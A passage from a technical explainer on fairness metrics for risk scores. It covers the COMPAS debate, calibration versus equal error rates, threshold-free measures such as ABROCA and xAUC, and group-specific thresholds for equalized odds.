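| Base rate (rearrested) | 51 | 39 |
| Precision | 63 | 59 |

The equalized odds gap is 21.4 percentage points. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants because, among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to be labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that the labels were about equally reliable for both groups, which the precision figures roughly support. The scores are also calibrated by race, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score are rearrested at similar rates.

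The identity shows how both sides could be right. The Black FPR is 1.91 times the White FPR, which is the product of the ratio of base-rate odds (1.63), the ratio of TPRs (1.38) and a precision term (0.85). The precision term is below 1 because precision is slightly higher for Black defendants, so it narrows the FPR gap.

ProPublica's figures describe one cut-off, but a different model built on the same data gives an idea of the pattern at others. *Lab: Classifier performance & fairness*, an online teaching exercise, predicts reoffending in Broward County from age and number of prior offences alone, and lists the model's FPRs at a range of thresholds.

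| Threshold | FPR, Black | FPR, White | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.845 | 0.646 | 0.200 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.689 | 0.468 | 0.220 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.394 | 0.219 | 0.175 | 1.8 |
| 0.55 | 0.223 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.052 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.042 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 5.9 |

At a threshold of 0.5, this model's rates are close to those of COMPAS at a cut-off of 5. At 0.3, ProPublica's "almost twice" would have been "a third higher", and at 0.8 it would have been "almost six times", although the rate for White defendants at 0.8 comes from only seven people. The gap is in the same direction at every threshold listed, as one would expect if Black defendants have more of the high risk scores.

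Calibration has to hold for the groups being compared, and COMPAS scores are not calibrated by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who detained everyone scoring 6 or more would therefore detain women who were no more likely to reoffend than men who were released. Comparing outcomes at the same score reveals this bias at the margin directly, but comparing FPRs might miss it because women's lower base rate tends to lower their FPR.

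### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Some philosophers deny that unequal FPRs are unfair at all. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, asks the reader to imagine a lecturer grading papers from two discussion sections. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The lecturer makes mistakes, but 80% of the Bs in each section are deserved. Section 1 gets 10 Bs, 2 of them undeserved, and section 2 gets 20 Bs, 4 of them undeserved. If a B counts as the positive decision, the FPR is 2 out of 20 (10%) in section 1 and 4 out of 10 (40%) in section 2.

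Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A and got a B, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long thinks that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about the section. The lecturer, using the same rubric, would have given the same paper a B in section 1, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been there. Long generalises that if a gap gives the members of a group no reason to prefer belonging to the other group, they have no complaint about the procedure, and that a gap nobody can complain about is not unfair in itself.

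In Long's example, the lecturer's grades are calibrated for Bs but not for As. An A is deserved 90% of the time in section 1 (18 out of 20) but only 60% of the time in section 2 (6 out of 10). This flaw does not affect the argument. If both grades were right 80% of the time in both sections, the FPRs would be about 7% and 47%, which is an even wider gap.

Long also objects to what equal FPRs would require. With calibrated scores, closing the gap normally means raising the threshold for the group with the higher base rate or lowering it for the other group. If a high score leads to jail, this spares some Black defendants. But if the state instead gave cash to people at high risk of rearrest to help them stay out of trouble, closing the gap would mean refusing the money to some Black defendants and giving it to White defendants with the same risk. Long concludes that in the COMPAS case, equalizing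 FPRs happens to lead to an attractive policy for the wrong reason.

The argument depends on what would stay the same if a person belonged to the other group. Filbert's section has no effect on his paper, but a defendant's race can affect his criminal record. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that American police are more likely to arrest people from minorities for drug crimes than White people who commit the same offences. A Black defendant could reasonably think that, with the same behaviour, he would have had fewer arrests and a lower score if he were White. He would then have a reason to prefer the other group, and Long's premise would fail for him. Long partly accepts this, since he thinks the process around COMPAS is probably miscalibrated, because judges want to know who will commit a crime and the score predicts who will be arrested.

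### What calibration can miss

The distinction between crime and arrest matters because an auditor can check calibration only against recorded outcomes. Suppose that 60% of Black defendants and 60% of White defendants reoffend, and that police catch 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the White ones. The recorded base rates would be 51% and 39%, the same as in Broward County. A score that was perfectly calibrated to arrests would then overstate the difference in reoffending between the groups. An auditor might attribute the gap to base rates, but those rates would differ only because of policing.

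Nobody knows how much of the real difference arises this way. Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, but they cite evidence that it is small for violent crime, where the racial mix of people arrested matches the mix that victims report. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants were rearrested for violent offences, so arrest bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In lending, the recorded outcome is a missed payment, which is what the lender wants to predict.

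Calibrated scores can also leave out useful information. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, who tend to live in postcodes with high default rates. The bank scores applicants by postcode alone, ignoring their income and credit history. If Black and White applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups, and the bank can refuse nearly all the Black applicants, including many who would have qualified on their own records. American lenders once did something similar, called redlining, which is now illegal. A bank could produce the same result unintentionally by omitting useful information.

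The gap in the four-score example could have such a cause. If five in eight of the people in group B who score 0.6 have a true risk of 0.9 and the other three have a true risk of 0.1, the score is still calibrated. If the proportions are reversed among those who score 0.4, group B has the same risks as group A, and the whole gap arises because the model fails to distinguish B's high-risk members from its low-risk ones.

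However, an FPR gap is an unreliable sign of crude scores, as Corbett-Davies and Goel show with the Broward County data. They estimated each defendant's risk of violent rearrest and set the threshold at 25%. The estimates ranked Black defendants about as accurately as White ones (the areas under the ROC curves were 0.76 and 0.75), yet Black defendants had a much higher FPR. They then made the scores for Black defendants less accurate by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The FPRs became equal when the area had fallen to 0.57, only slightly better than guessing. This result depends on the threshold, because the average risk for Black defendants was 21% and merging therefore pulled their scores below 25%. With a threshold of 15%, merging would eventually have put all of them above the threshold and made their FPR 100%.

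We can't tell how much of a gap comes from real differences in risk without knowing each person's true risk, which real data don't contain. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) tests how much this matters by removing features from a dataset, estimating risk again from the rest, and comparing the results. It recommends using expert knowledge and collecting more data rather than relying on the model's own estimates.

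A gap in false positive rates can be good evidence of who bears a model's mistakes even when it is poor evidence of bias in the scores. People who are wrongly flagged are harmed whatever causes the gap. Of the 1,795 Black defendants in ProPublica's data who were not rearrested, 805 scored 5 or more. At the false positive rate for White defendants, about 421 would have. Long accepts that a high false positive rate can matter because jailing many harmless people from one community can do damage that grows with each case, and can lead outsiders to draw unfair conclusions about the group. Long would respond by counting each false positive in that community as more harmful, and so raising its threshold, rather than by equalising the rates.

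### Calibrated scores with equal error rates at one threshold

Long states that, with calibrated scores and a shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate necessarily has the higher FPR. The blood test is a counterexample. Its calibrated scores are 0.8 and 0.2 for women and 0.65 and 0.11 for men, so a threshold of 0.5 flags exactly the people who test positive. The TPR is then 0.8 and the FPR 0.2 for both sexes.

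Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out when such scores exist. The impossibility results apply calibration and equal error rates to the same output, either the score or the decision. Reich and Vijaykumar require calibration of the score and equal error rates only of the decision. They start from the fact that the people at or above a threshold $t$ on a calibrated score have an average risk of at least $t$, and the people below it have an average risk of less than $t$. Any decision rule that meets both conditions in each group can come from a calibrated score. Write $p_L$ for the lower base rate and $p_H$ for the higher. With equal TPRs and FPRs, the conditions become

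$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \ge \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1-p_L}{p_L}, \qquad \frac{1-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}} > \frac{1-t}{t}\cdot\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}.$$

The left inequality keeps precision high enough in the group with the lower base rate, and the right one keeps missed positives rare enough in the group with the higher base rate. This pair of rates must also be achievable in both groups with the available data, so it must lie on or below both ROC curves. Better data raise the curves and make the conditions easier to meet. More extreme thresholds make them harder to meet, until the only solutions are to flag everyone or no one.

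COMPAS meets the conditions at a threshold of 0.5. With base rates of 39% and 51%, the TPR must be at least 1.56 times the FPR, and the true negative rate must be more than 1.04 times the false negative rate. A TPR of 0.377 and an FPR of 0.235 satisfy both requirements. A court could crudely achieve these rates by labelling as high risk only a random 52% of the Black defendants who score 5 or more, and by correctly labelling fewer White reoffenders as high risk. Reich and Vijaykumar's method instead searches for the most accurate solution, and they report that it removes the COMPAS error gaps while keeping the scores calibrated.

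The drawback is easier to see with the family-history scores. The most accurate rule with equal error rates flags all 200 men with a family history and about 65 of the 800 without one, but only about 338 of the 500 women with a family history. Both sexes then have a TPR of 0.54 and an FPR of 0.135. Calibrated scores that produce these decisions are 0.8 and 0.35 for women and 0.65 and 0.2 for men. The model has to give about 162 women with an 80% risk a score of 0.35, and about 65 men with a 20% risk a score of 0.65. The clinic makes 536 mistakes instead of 400. The redlining scores were misleading because they merged people with different risks in the same way, though here the merging is done to equalize error rates.

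The equality also disappears when the threshold moves. The table gives the equalized odds gap for three sets of scores, all calibrated for both sexes.

| Threshold | Family history | Family history, adjusted for equal rates at 0.5 | Blood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adjusting the family-history scores removes the gap at 0.5 and makes it much larger at 0.3 and 0.7. Reich and Vijaykumar assume that the decision-maker's threshold is known and fixed. They set it at $k/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative. If a lender's costs change after the scores are built, the guarantee no longer holds.

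### A true positive rate adjusted for risk

An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats equal risks equally can try to remove the effect of the risk distributions from the gap. Hegarty, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Algorithm Fairness Requires Adjustment for Risk Distribution Differences*, propose an adjusted TPR for this purpose. It is the TPR that a group would have if its members had the same mix of risks as a reference group and the model went on treating people at each level of risk as it does now. Write $q(r)$ for the share of a group's members with true risk $r$ whom the model flags at the chosen threshold, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference group's distribution of risk. Then

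$$\text{adjusted TPR} = \frac{\int_0^1 r\,q(r)\,g_{\text{ref}}(r)\,dr}{\int_0^1 r\,g_{\text{ref}}(r)\,dr}.$$

In the family-history example, women are the reference group. The clinic flags every man with a risk of 0.8 and no man with a risk of 0.2. If half of the men had a family history, as half of the women do, the clinic would catch 400 of 500 male carriers. The men's adjusted TPR is 0.8, the same as the women's, so the raw gap of 0.3 comes entirely from the difference in risk.

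Now suppose that the model understates the risk of half the men with a family history and gives them a score of 0.4. The men's raw TPR is 80 out of 320, or 0.25. Their adjusted TPR is 0.4, because the clinic now flags only half of the higher-risk men. The adjustment reduces the gap from 0.55 to 0.4, and the remaining gap points to a fault in the model. Hegarty and colleagues tested the measure on simulated models with various calibration errors. They also applied it to a model that predicts which hospital patients will die within six months, so that doctors can refer them for palliative care in time.

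The size of an adjusted gap depends on the reference group. With men as the reference in the faulty model, the women's adjusted TPR is 0.5 and the men's is 0.25, so the gap is 0.25 instead of 0.4. The adjustment also requires the two groups' risks to overlap. It can't be made in the four-score example because nobody in group A has a risk of 0.6 or 0.4. Like the raw TPR, the adjusted gap is specific to one threshold.

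The adjusted TPR depends on the recorded outcomes and on the information in the score, so it can miss the same kinds of bias as calibration. If police arrest one group more readily, the estimated risks will be wrong, and so will the adjustment. If the bank that scores by postcode approves everyone above the same score, the adjusted gap between Black and White applicants will be zero.

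## Measures that do not depend on one threshold

An auditor who knows the threshold can measure both gaps there. Often nobody knows the threshold, because the people who build a score don't control how others use it. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2023) describes two such cases. In one, a company produces the score and somebody else makes the decisions, as with COMPAS. In the other, a lender uses the score to set a price, so there is no yes-or-no decision. *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis* (Gardner, Brooks and Baker, 2019) adds a third. A university may use one dropout prediction to offer several kinds of help, and expensive help needs a stricter threshold than cheap help.

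### Equalized odds for the score itself

The most demanding solution is to require fairness of the score and not of the decision. Write $R$ for the score. It satisfies equalized odds if, for every value $r$ and for both outcomes $y$,

$$\Pr\{R \le r \mid A=0, Y=y\} = \Pr\{R \le r \mid A=1, Y=y\}.$$

If a score satisfies equalized odds, the positives of the two groups have the same distribution of scores, and so do the negatives, so the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate are zero at every threshold. The converse also holds, because the rates at all thresholds together determine the whole distribution. Hardt and colleagues note that any other rule based on the score alone also satisfies equalized odds, including a lender's rule for setting prices.

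The blood test in the previous section satisfies equalized odds at every threshold if the score is the raw test result and not a probability calibrated for each sex. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score cannot both satisfy equalized odds and be calibrated within each group. If a decision-maker requires equalized odds for the score, the same score will therefore mean a different risk in each group.

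In return, the property still holds when base rates change. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, point out that it concerns only people with the same outcome. If a disease becomes more common among women but the distribution of scores among sick women stays the same, the gaps stay at zero. Demographic parity can break when base rates change, because a group's overall acceptance rate depends on the share of its members who are positive.

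### Training a model for every threshold

In 2020 Chen and Wu proposed building the property into training. Their starting point was the limit on the gap described earlier. Suppose that the two groups' score densities never differ by more than $\varepsilon_1$ among positives and $\varepsilon_0$ among negatives. For scores between 0 and 1,

$$\text{average odds gap at } t \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1)\cdot\min\{t,\,1-t\} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{4}(\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1).$$

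If both densities differ by at most 0.4, for example, the gap can't exceed 0.2 at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.04 at 0.9. Shrinking $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ lowers the limit everywhere at once. Their method therefore adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \eta\,\big[d(\text{positives}) + d(\text{negatives})\big].$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart the two groups' score distributions are, and $\eta$ sets how much the training process gives up in accuracy to bring them together. Chen and Wu calculate $d$ in two ways. One builds a histogram of each group's scores with smoothed edges, so that small changes to the model change the penalty smoothly. The other assumes that raw scores are normal and compares only means and variances. For means $m_0, m_1$ and standard deviations $s_0, s_1$,

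$$d = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(m_0-m_1)^2+s_0^2}{s_1^2} + \frac{(m_0-m_1)^2+s_1^2}{s_0^2} - 2\right].$$

For the positives, the penalty is 0.25 in the shift example and 1.125 in the spread example, even though the shift example has the larger peak gap (0.197 against 0.161). It is zero only when there is no gap, but it does not reliably indicate how large a gap is.

On the COMPAS data, Chen and Wu trained three kinds of classifier with each version of the penalty, for six models in total. The models use race in training but not for prediction. As the threshold moved from 0.3 to 0.7, each model's average odds gap varied by 0.040 to 0.109, compared with 0.123 for the ordinary model and 0.154 for the earlier method that aimed at equalized odds. Accuracy fell from 68.4% to about 63%, roughly the same as with the earlier method.

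A gap that hardly varies can still be large. Of the six models, the one whose gap varied least had a gap of 0.096 at the default threshold, about half that of the ordinary model. The evidence comes from one dataset with a single random split into training and test data.

More recent methods try to match the groups on what the model computes before it produces a score. Parikh and colleagues tested one such method on seven prediction tasks, two of them using chest X-rays, after removing half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate. Matching the groups separately among positives and among negatives reduced the equalized odds gap on six tasks, for instance from 0.28 to 0.08 on Adult and from 0.15 to 0.04 on COMPAS. The area under the ROC curve fell by at most 0.03. On the seventh task, where one group had fewer than 80 cases of one outcome, the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.28.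 Calibration worsened, as the theory predicts. On Adult, the difference in precision between the groups rose from 0.18 to 0.40.

They also describe a subtler drawback. If the patients with a disease are sicker in one group than in the other, matching the distributions forces the model to treat a moderately ill patient from one group like a severely ill patient from the other. The model would then hide a difference that doctors need to know about.

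Other researchers still train for a single threshold. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* fixes SAFER's threshold before training, using a cost estimate or a regulation if there is one, and trains a new model when the threshold changes. This avoids restricting the score at thresholds nobody will use, but it doesn't help a company that sells one score to many customers.

### The average gap and the largest gap

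Most scores do not satisfy equalized odds, so auditors need to summarise how far a score falls short. The simplest summary is the average absolute gap over all thresholds. In the four-score example, the absolute TPR gap is 0.1 over a stretch of thresholds 0.3 wide, 0.3 over a stretch 0.2 wide, and 0.9 over a stretch 0.3 wide. The average is $0.03 + 0.06 + 0.27 = 0.36$.

Becker and colleagues show that this average equals the Wasserstein distance between the scores of the two groups' positives, divided by the length of the score range. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's.

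Averaging the signed gap instead gives the difference between the two groups' mean scores, which is 0.30 in the four-score example. This is smaller than the average absolute gap because group B's small lead at low thresholds offsets part of A's lead at high ones. In the spread example it is zero. The signed average can be estimated more precisely than the gap at a single threshold, which reduces each score to a yes or no and discards the rest of the information. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) compared men and women with high incomes in the Adult data. Men's average score was higher by 0.101, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.074 to 0.129. The TPR gap at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.122, with a wider interval, from 0.082 to 0.162.

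A gap averaged over thresholds depends on the scale of the scores. In the shift example, the area under the TPR gap is 0.5, so the average gap over raw scores from −4 to 6 is 0.05. The average FPR gap is also 0.05. If the standard logistic function converts the scores to numbers between 0 and 1, the averages become 0.066 for the TPR and 0.102 for the FPR, although the model still ranks everyone in the same order. Becker and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by stretching the part of the scale where the gap is small.

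Their remedy is to use each person's score in turn as the threshold and average the resulting gaps. Converting the scores does not change this average as long as people stay in the same order. The average is 0.325 in the four-score example and 0.096 in the shift example, for both the TPR and the FPR. For COMPAS, the average gaps between Black and White defendants are 0.161 for the TPR and 0.154 for the FPR, and both gaps disadvantage Black defendants at every threshold.

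This weighting has its own bias. Half of the people score below the median, so half of the thresholds in the average select more than half of everyone. Rules that flag between 10% and 20% of people, like those in the course-withdrawal study, get only a tenth of the weight. The average is almost uninformative for a programme that accepts the top 2%.

The largest gap over all thresholds requires no choice of weights. For the TPR, it is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two groups' score distributions for positives. For equalized odds, it is the larger of that distance and its counterpart for negatives. No shared threshold can produce a larger gap, but the worst threshold may be one that nobody would choose. The largest gap is also very sensitive to chance. When the groups' positives have identical score distributions, the largest TPR gap in a sample averages about 0.12 with 100 positives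 in each group and about 0.012 with 10,000.

### The area between two ROC curves

Gardner and colleagues proposed a measure called ABROCA, short for "absolute between-ROC area". It is the area between the two groups' ROC curves:

$$\text{ABROCA} = \int_0^1 \big|\text{ROC}_A(x) - \text{ROC}_B(x)\big|\,dx,$$

where $\text{ROC}_A(x)$ is group A's TPR when its FPR is $x$. Auditors had often compared the areas under the two curves, but if the curves cross, an advantage for one group on one side of the crossing cancels an advantage for the other group on the other side. Taking the absolute value prevents this. When the curves don't cross, ABROCA is just the difference between the two areas. In the four-score example these are 0.9 for group A and 0.6 for group B, so ABROCA is 0.3.

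One study used ABROCA to measure differences between men and women in the performance of five models that predict who will drop out of online courses. The test data covered 44 courses and more than a million students. Average ABROCA ranged from 0.018 to 0.035 across the models. The model with the lowest value also had the lowest area under the ROC curve, 0.558, which is barely better than guessing. Any model that guesses at random for both groups has an ABROCA of zero. The most accurate model, a classification tree, had an area of 0.715 and an average ABROCA of 0.028, lower than that of three less accurate models, so fairness by this measure does not always require giving up accuracy.

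ABROCA compares the groups at equal FPRs, not at equal thresholds. In the shift example, the two ROC curves are identical, so ABROCA is zero, but there is a gap at every shared threshold, and it reaches 0.197. For example, an FPR of 0.2 requires a threshold of 0.84 in group A and 0.34 in group B. ABROCA is therefore a good measure of whether the score separates positives from negatives equally well in each group, but it does not measure the gap at a shared threshold.

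For one business course, Gardner and colleagues mark four points where the ROC curves for men and women cross, and treat them as thresholds at which the model achieves equalized odds. A shared threshold achieves equalized odds at a crossing only if both groups reach that point at the same score.

ABROCA can also miss gaps between groups in real data. On COMPAS, ABROCA is 0.016, which Becker and colleagues found was not statistically significant, while the average TPR gap is ten times as large. On Adult, a logistic regression was less likely to give a positive prediction to women with high incomes than to men with high incomes at every shared threshold, even though its ROC curve was higher for women almost everywhere, which would suggest that it favoured them. Becker and colleagues prove that if the average TPR and FPR gaps are both zero, ABROCA must be zero, but that the reverse is not true.

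ABROCA also tends to be too high in small samples, because it can't be negative and random differences between the curves add to it. In simulations for *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2024) found that chance inflated ABROCA even when the two populations had the same ROC curve. The distribution of ABROCA values was strongly skewed, and the skew depended on the sample size and how rare one of the outcomes was.

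Some auditors have changed their practice in response. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that track what students know, shuffles the students' group labels 200 times and checks how often the shuffled data give an ABROCA as large as the real one. It does not treat a confidence interval that excludes zero as evidence of a group difference, because ABROCA can't be negative and random variation alone pushes it above zero. It also reports the equalized odds gap at a threshold of 0.5, which can reveal differences that ABROCA misses, but only at that threshold.

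### Ranking across groups

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, compare the groups by ranking people from one against people from the other. The area under a group's ROC curve is the probability that a random positive from the group scores higher than a random negative from the same group. Their measure, xAUC, takes the positive and the negative from different groups:

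$$\text{xAUC}(A,B) = \Pr\{\text{a random positive from } A \text{ scores above a random negative from } B\}.$$

The xAUC disparity is $\text{xAUC}(A,B) - \text{xAUC}(B,A)$. For normal scores there is a simple formula. In the shift example,

$$\text{xAUC}(A,B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2-(-0.5)}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.961, \qquad \text{xAUC}(B,A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5-0}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.856.$$

The disparity is 0.106. If a lender ranks all its applicants together, a creditworthy applicant from group B has a 0.144 probability of ranking below an uncreditworthy applicant from group A. This is almost four times the probability that a creditworthy applicant from A ranks below an uncreditworthy applicant from B (0.039).

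Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the COMPAS data in which a high score means that a defendant is unlikely to reoffend. The areas under the ROC curves were similar, 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for White defendants. COMPAS's developer had used the same kind of comparison to defend its own scores. But in pairs of a Black defendant who did not reoffend and a White defendant who did, the model scored the Black defendant higher only 60.4% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In pairs of a White defendant who did not reoffend and a Black defendant who did, it scored the White defendant higher 81.3% of the time. The model also ranked 15 White reoffenders as safer than nearly every Black defendant who did not reoffend.

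Kallus and Zhou's scores were calibrated within each group. This disparity can arise even when scores are accurate, so it is open to the same objection as unequal error rates. The family-history scores in the previous section are accurate for everyone, but with ties counted as half, a female carrier outranks a male non-carrier 87% of the time, while a male carrier outranks a female non-carrier 65% of the time. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when base rates differ, treating the disparity as unfair assumes that people with the same outcome should face similar risks of being misranked regardless of group.

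The xAUC disparity can also be zero when the gaps are large. In the four-score example, group A's high scorers rank above everyone in B and A's low scorers rank below everyone in B. Both xAUCs are 0.9, so the disparity is zero, although the equalized odds gap is 0.9 at two thresholds. The next table compares the measures on three examples. The last column uses the example with four peaks, in which positives score six units above negatives and the standard deviation is 1 in group A and 2 in group B.

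| Measure | Four scores | Shift | Different spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest equalized odds gap | 0.9 | 0.197 | 0.161 |
| TPR gap, averaged over people's scores | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.055 |
| ABROCA | 0.3 | 0 | 0.017 |
| xAUC disparity | 0 | 0.106 | 0 |

The last two columns assume equally sized groups and a base rate of one half. An auditor using both ABROCA and xAUC would catch the problem in the first two examples but could easily miss it in the third, because group B's extra positives at one end of the scale balance its missing positives at the other.

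### Limiting the thresholds that count

All of these summaries except the largest gap include thresholds that nobody would use, and the largest gap may occur at one. The usual fix is to measure only over a plausible range of thresholds. Suppose the lender in the shift example expects to set its threshold at a raw score between 1.25 and 3, which would accept between 38% and 6% of applicants. Over this range, the average TPR gap is 0.166, more than three times its average over the whole scale, while the average FPR gap is only 0.019. The lender's main problem is therefore refusing creditworthy applicants from group B.

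Vogel and colleagues apply the same idea during training, using constraints on ROC curves that make the decisions fair over a chosen range of thresholds. Gardner and colleagues suggest restricting ABROCA in a similar way, by changing the limits of the integral. However, the integral runs over FPRs, and limits on FPR don't translate directly into limits on the threshold, because one threshold gives each group a different FPR. In the shift example, ABROCA is zero over any range of FPRs.

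A restricted measure does not show the gaps at thresholds outside its range. If a change in the economy led this lender to lower its threshold to 0, the TPR gap would be only 0.044, but the FPR gap would be 0.191, ten times the average in the audit. A measure that does not depend on one threshold is useful because thresholds can change in this way, so its range has to include the thresholds that users may adopt later as well as those they use now.

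The choice of threshold range can also make the model look fairer. In the shift example, the equalized odds gap peaks at 0.197 at two thresholds, but both lie outside the range from 0.5 to 1, where the largest gap is 0.150. A company that sells the score would benefit from such a range, so its customers or a regulator should set the limits before anyone sees the results. If the range is stated as a share of people selected, such as the top 5% to 20%, the company cannot change the result by rescaling the scores.

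A narrower range of thresholds has fewer people with scores inside it, so averaging over it adds less precision than averaging over a wider range would. This matters most for very strict thresholds, where few people score high enough to be counted. If several kinds of users rely on the same score, each may need a separate range, and a model that looks fairest over one range may not look fairest over another.

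## Separate thresholds for each group

When a lender moves a shared threshold, both groups' error rates change at once, and often no useful setting makes them equal. With separate thresholds, the lender can adjust one group's error rates without changing the other's. Hardt and colleagues proposed this in 2016 to repair a trained model without retraining it. To choose the thresholds, the lender needs only counts of how many positives and negatives in each group had each score in past cases. To apply them, it needs each new applicant's score and group.

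### One threshold per group for equal opportunity

The lender draws an ROC curve for each group, picks a target TPR, and finds each group's threshold for that TPR, which makes the equal opportunity gap zero. It then calculates the cost of the resulting errors, repeats this for other targets, and keeps the target with the lowest cost. If the ROC curves have the usual bowed shape, the cost falls to a single minimum and then rises as the target increases, so a short search finds the best target.

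Two fixed thresholds are enough to equalize the groups' TPRs when scores vary smoothly. When many people share a score, the lender may have to accept some of them at random. In the four-score example, group A's TPR can only be 0, 0.9 or 1, and group B's 0, 0.6 or 1. The lender could give both groups a TPR of 0.6 by accepting all of B's high scorers and a random two thirds of A's.

Equal opportunity only requires equal true positive rates, so false positive rates can differ between groups. Suppose a score separates positives from negatives less well in group B than in group A. Within each group, the scores of positives and of negatives are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Negatives have a mean of 0 in both groups, while positives have a mean of 2 in A and 1 in B. Each group has 500 people, half of them positive. At a shared threshold of 1, the TPR is 0.841 in A and 0.5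 in B, and the FPR is 0.159 in both.

Lowering B's threshold to 0 raises its TPR to 0.841 and closes the equal opportunity gap. But B's positives score only one unit above its negatives on average, so the lower threshold also raises B's FPR to 0.5. The groups' FPRs now differ by 0.341, as much as their TPRs did before. A lender would approve 125 of B's 250 defaulters instead of 40.

*Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* gives a general upper bound on the FPR gap that remains once the TPRs match. The bound has two parts: the largest FPR difference between the groups at any shared threshold, and a multiple of the largest such TPR difference. In the weaker-score example, negatives have the same score distribution in both groups, so the remaining gap comes entirely from the distance between the two thresholds.

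### Randomising for equalized odds

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the ROC diagram. Separate thresholds can achieve this only where the two groups' ROC curves meet. In the weaker-score example, B's curve lies below A's everywhere except at the two corners.

Hardt and colleagues get around this by randomising. If a lender uses one threshold for a random part of a group and another for the rest, the group's true and false positive rates fall on the straight line between those thresholds' points on its ROC curve. By varying the thresholds and the proportions, the lender can reach every point between the curve and the diagonal. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender needs a point that both groups can reach. The best choices lie on the upper edge of the area where the groups' regions overlap, which follows whichever curve is lower at each point.

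In the example, the lender could keep B's threshold at 1 and bring A down to B's rates. It would apply the threshold of 1 to a random half of A and accept 15.9% of the other half by lottery, ignoring their scores. A's TPR is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.841 + 0.159) = 0.5$ and its FPR is 0.159, the same as B's. The lottery doesn't help B and makes the decisions about A less accurate, which philosophers call levelling down.

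A better solution puts both groups at B's most accurate point, where B's threshold is 0.5. To do this, the lender accepts everyone in A who scores above 2.27, refuses everyone in A who scores below −0.27 and flips a coin for the rest. The coin flip applies to 59% of group A, including people with a 92% chance of being positive and people with an 8% chance.

| Rule | TPR, A | FPR, A | TPR, B | FPR, B | Equalized odds gap | Errors per 1,000 people |
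|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold of 1 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.500 | 0.159 | 0.341 | 244 |
| A at 1, B at 0 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.500 | 0.341 | 244 |
| B at 1, lottery for half of A | 0.500 | 0.159 | 0.500 | 0.159 | 0 | 329 |
| B at 0.5, coin flips in A | 0.691 | 0.309 | 0.691 | 0.309 | 0 | 309 |

Some organisations have a model's yes-or-no decisions but not the scores behind them. They can still equalize the odds by reversing some decisions at random, and Hardt and colleagues show how to find the best way with a small linear program, an optimisation whose objective and constraints are all linear. Without the scores, though, the lender in the example could do no better than the lottery, with 329 errors instead of 309. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) prove more generally in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* that, if the ROC curves are bowed, combining random reversals with new thresholds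 gives higher accuracy than reversals alone for the same equalized odds gap.

### When separate thresholds remove both gaps

In the shift example, both groups have the same ROC curve, so thresholds half a unit apart put them at the same point on it. With a threshold of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, each group has a TPR of 0.841 and an FPR of 0.159, and the lender doesn't need to randomise. If the groups are the same size and half of each is positive, these thresholds produce 159 errors per 1,000 people, compared with 166 at the best shared threshold.

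Hardt and colleagues call ROC curves like these "matching". When the curves match, a lender can always satisfy equalized odds with one fixed threshold per group.

The same pattern of scores can have different causes. In one of two cases invented by Hardt and colleagues, an applicant's financial record predicts repayment in the same way for both groups, but the groups repay at different rates, so the most accurate model adds points for belonging to one group. In the other case, wealth determines the chance of repayment and one group has less of it, so the most accurate model uses wealth and ignores the group. Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both cases, which means that no test using only these three can distinguish them. Separate thresholds would remove racial profiling in the first case but introduce what Hardt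 and colleagues call "corrective discrimination" in the second.

### Credit scores and the cost to a lender

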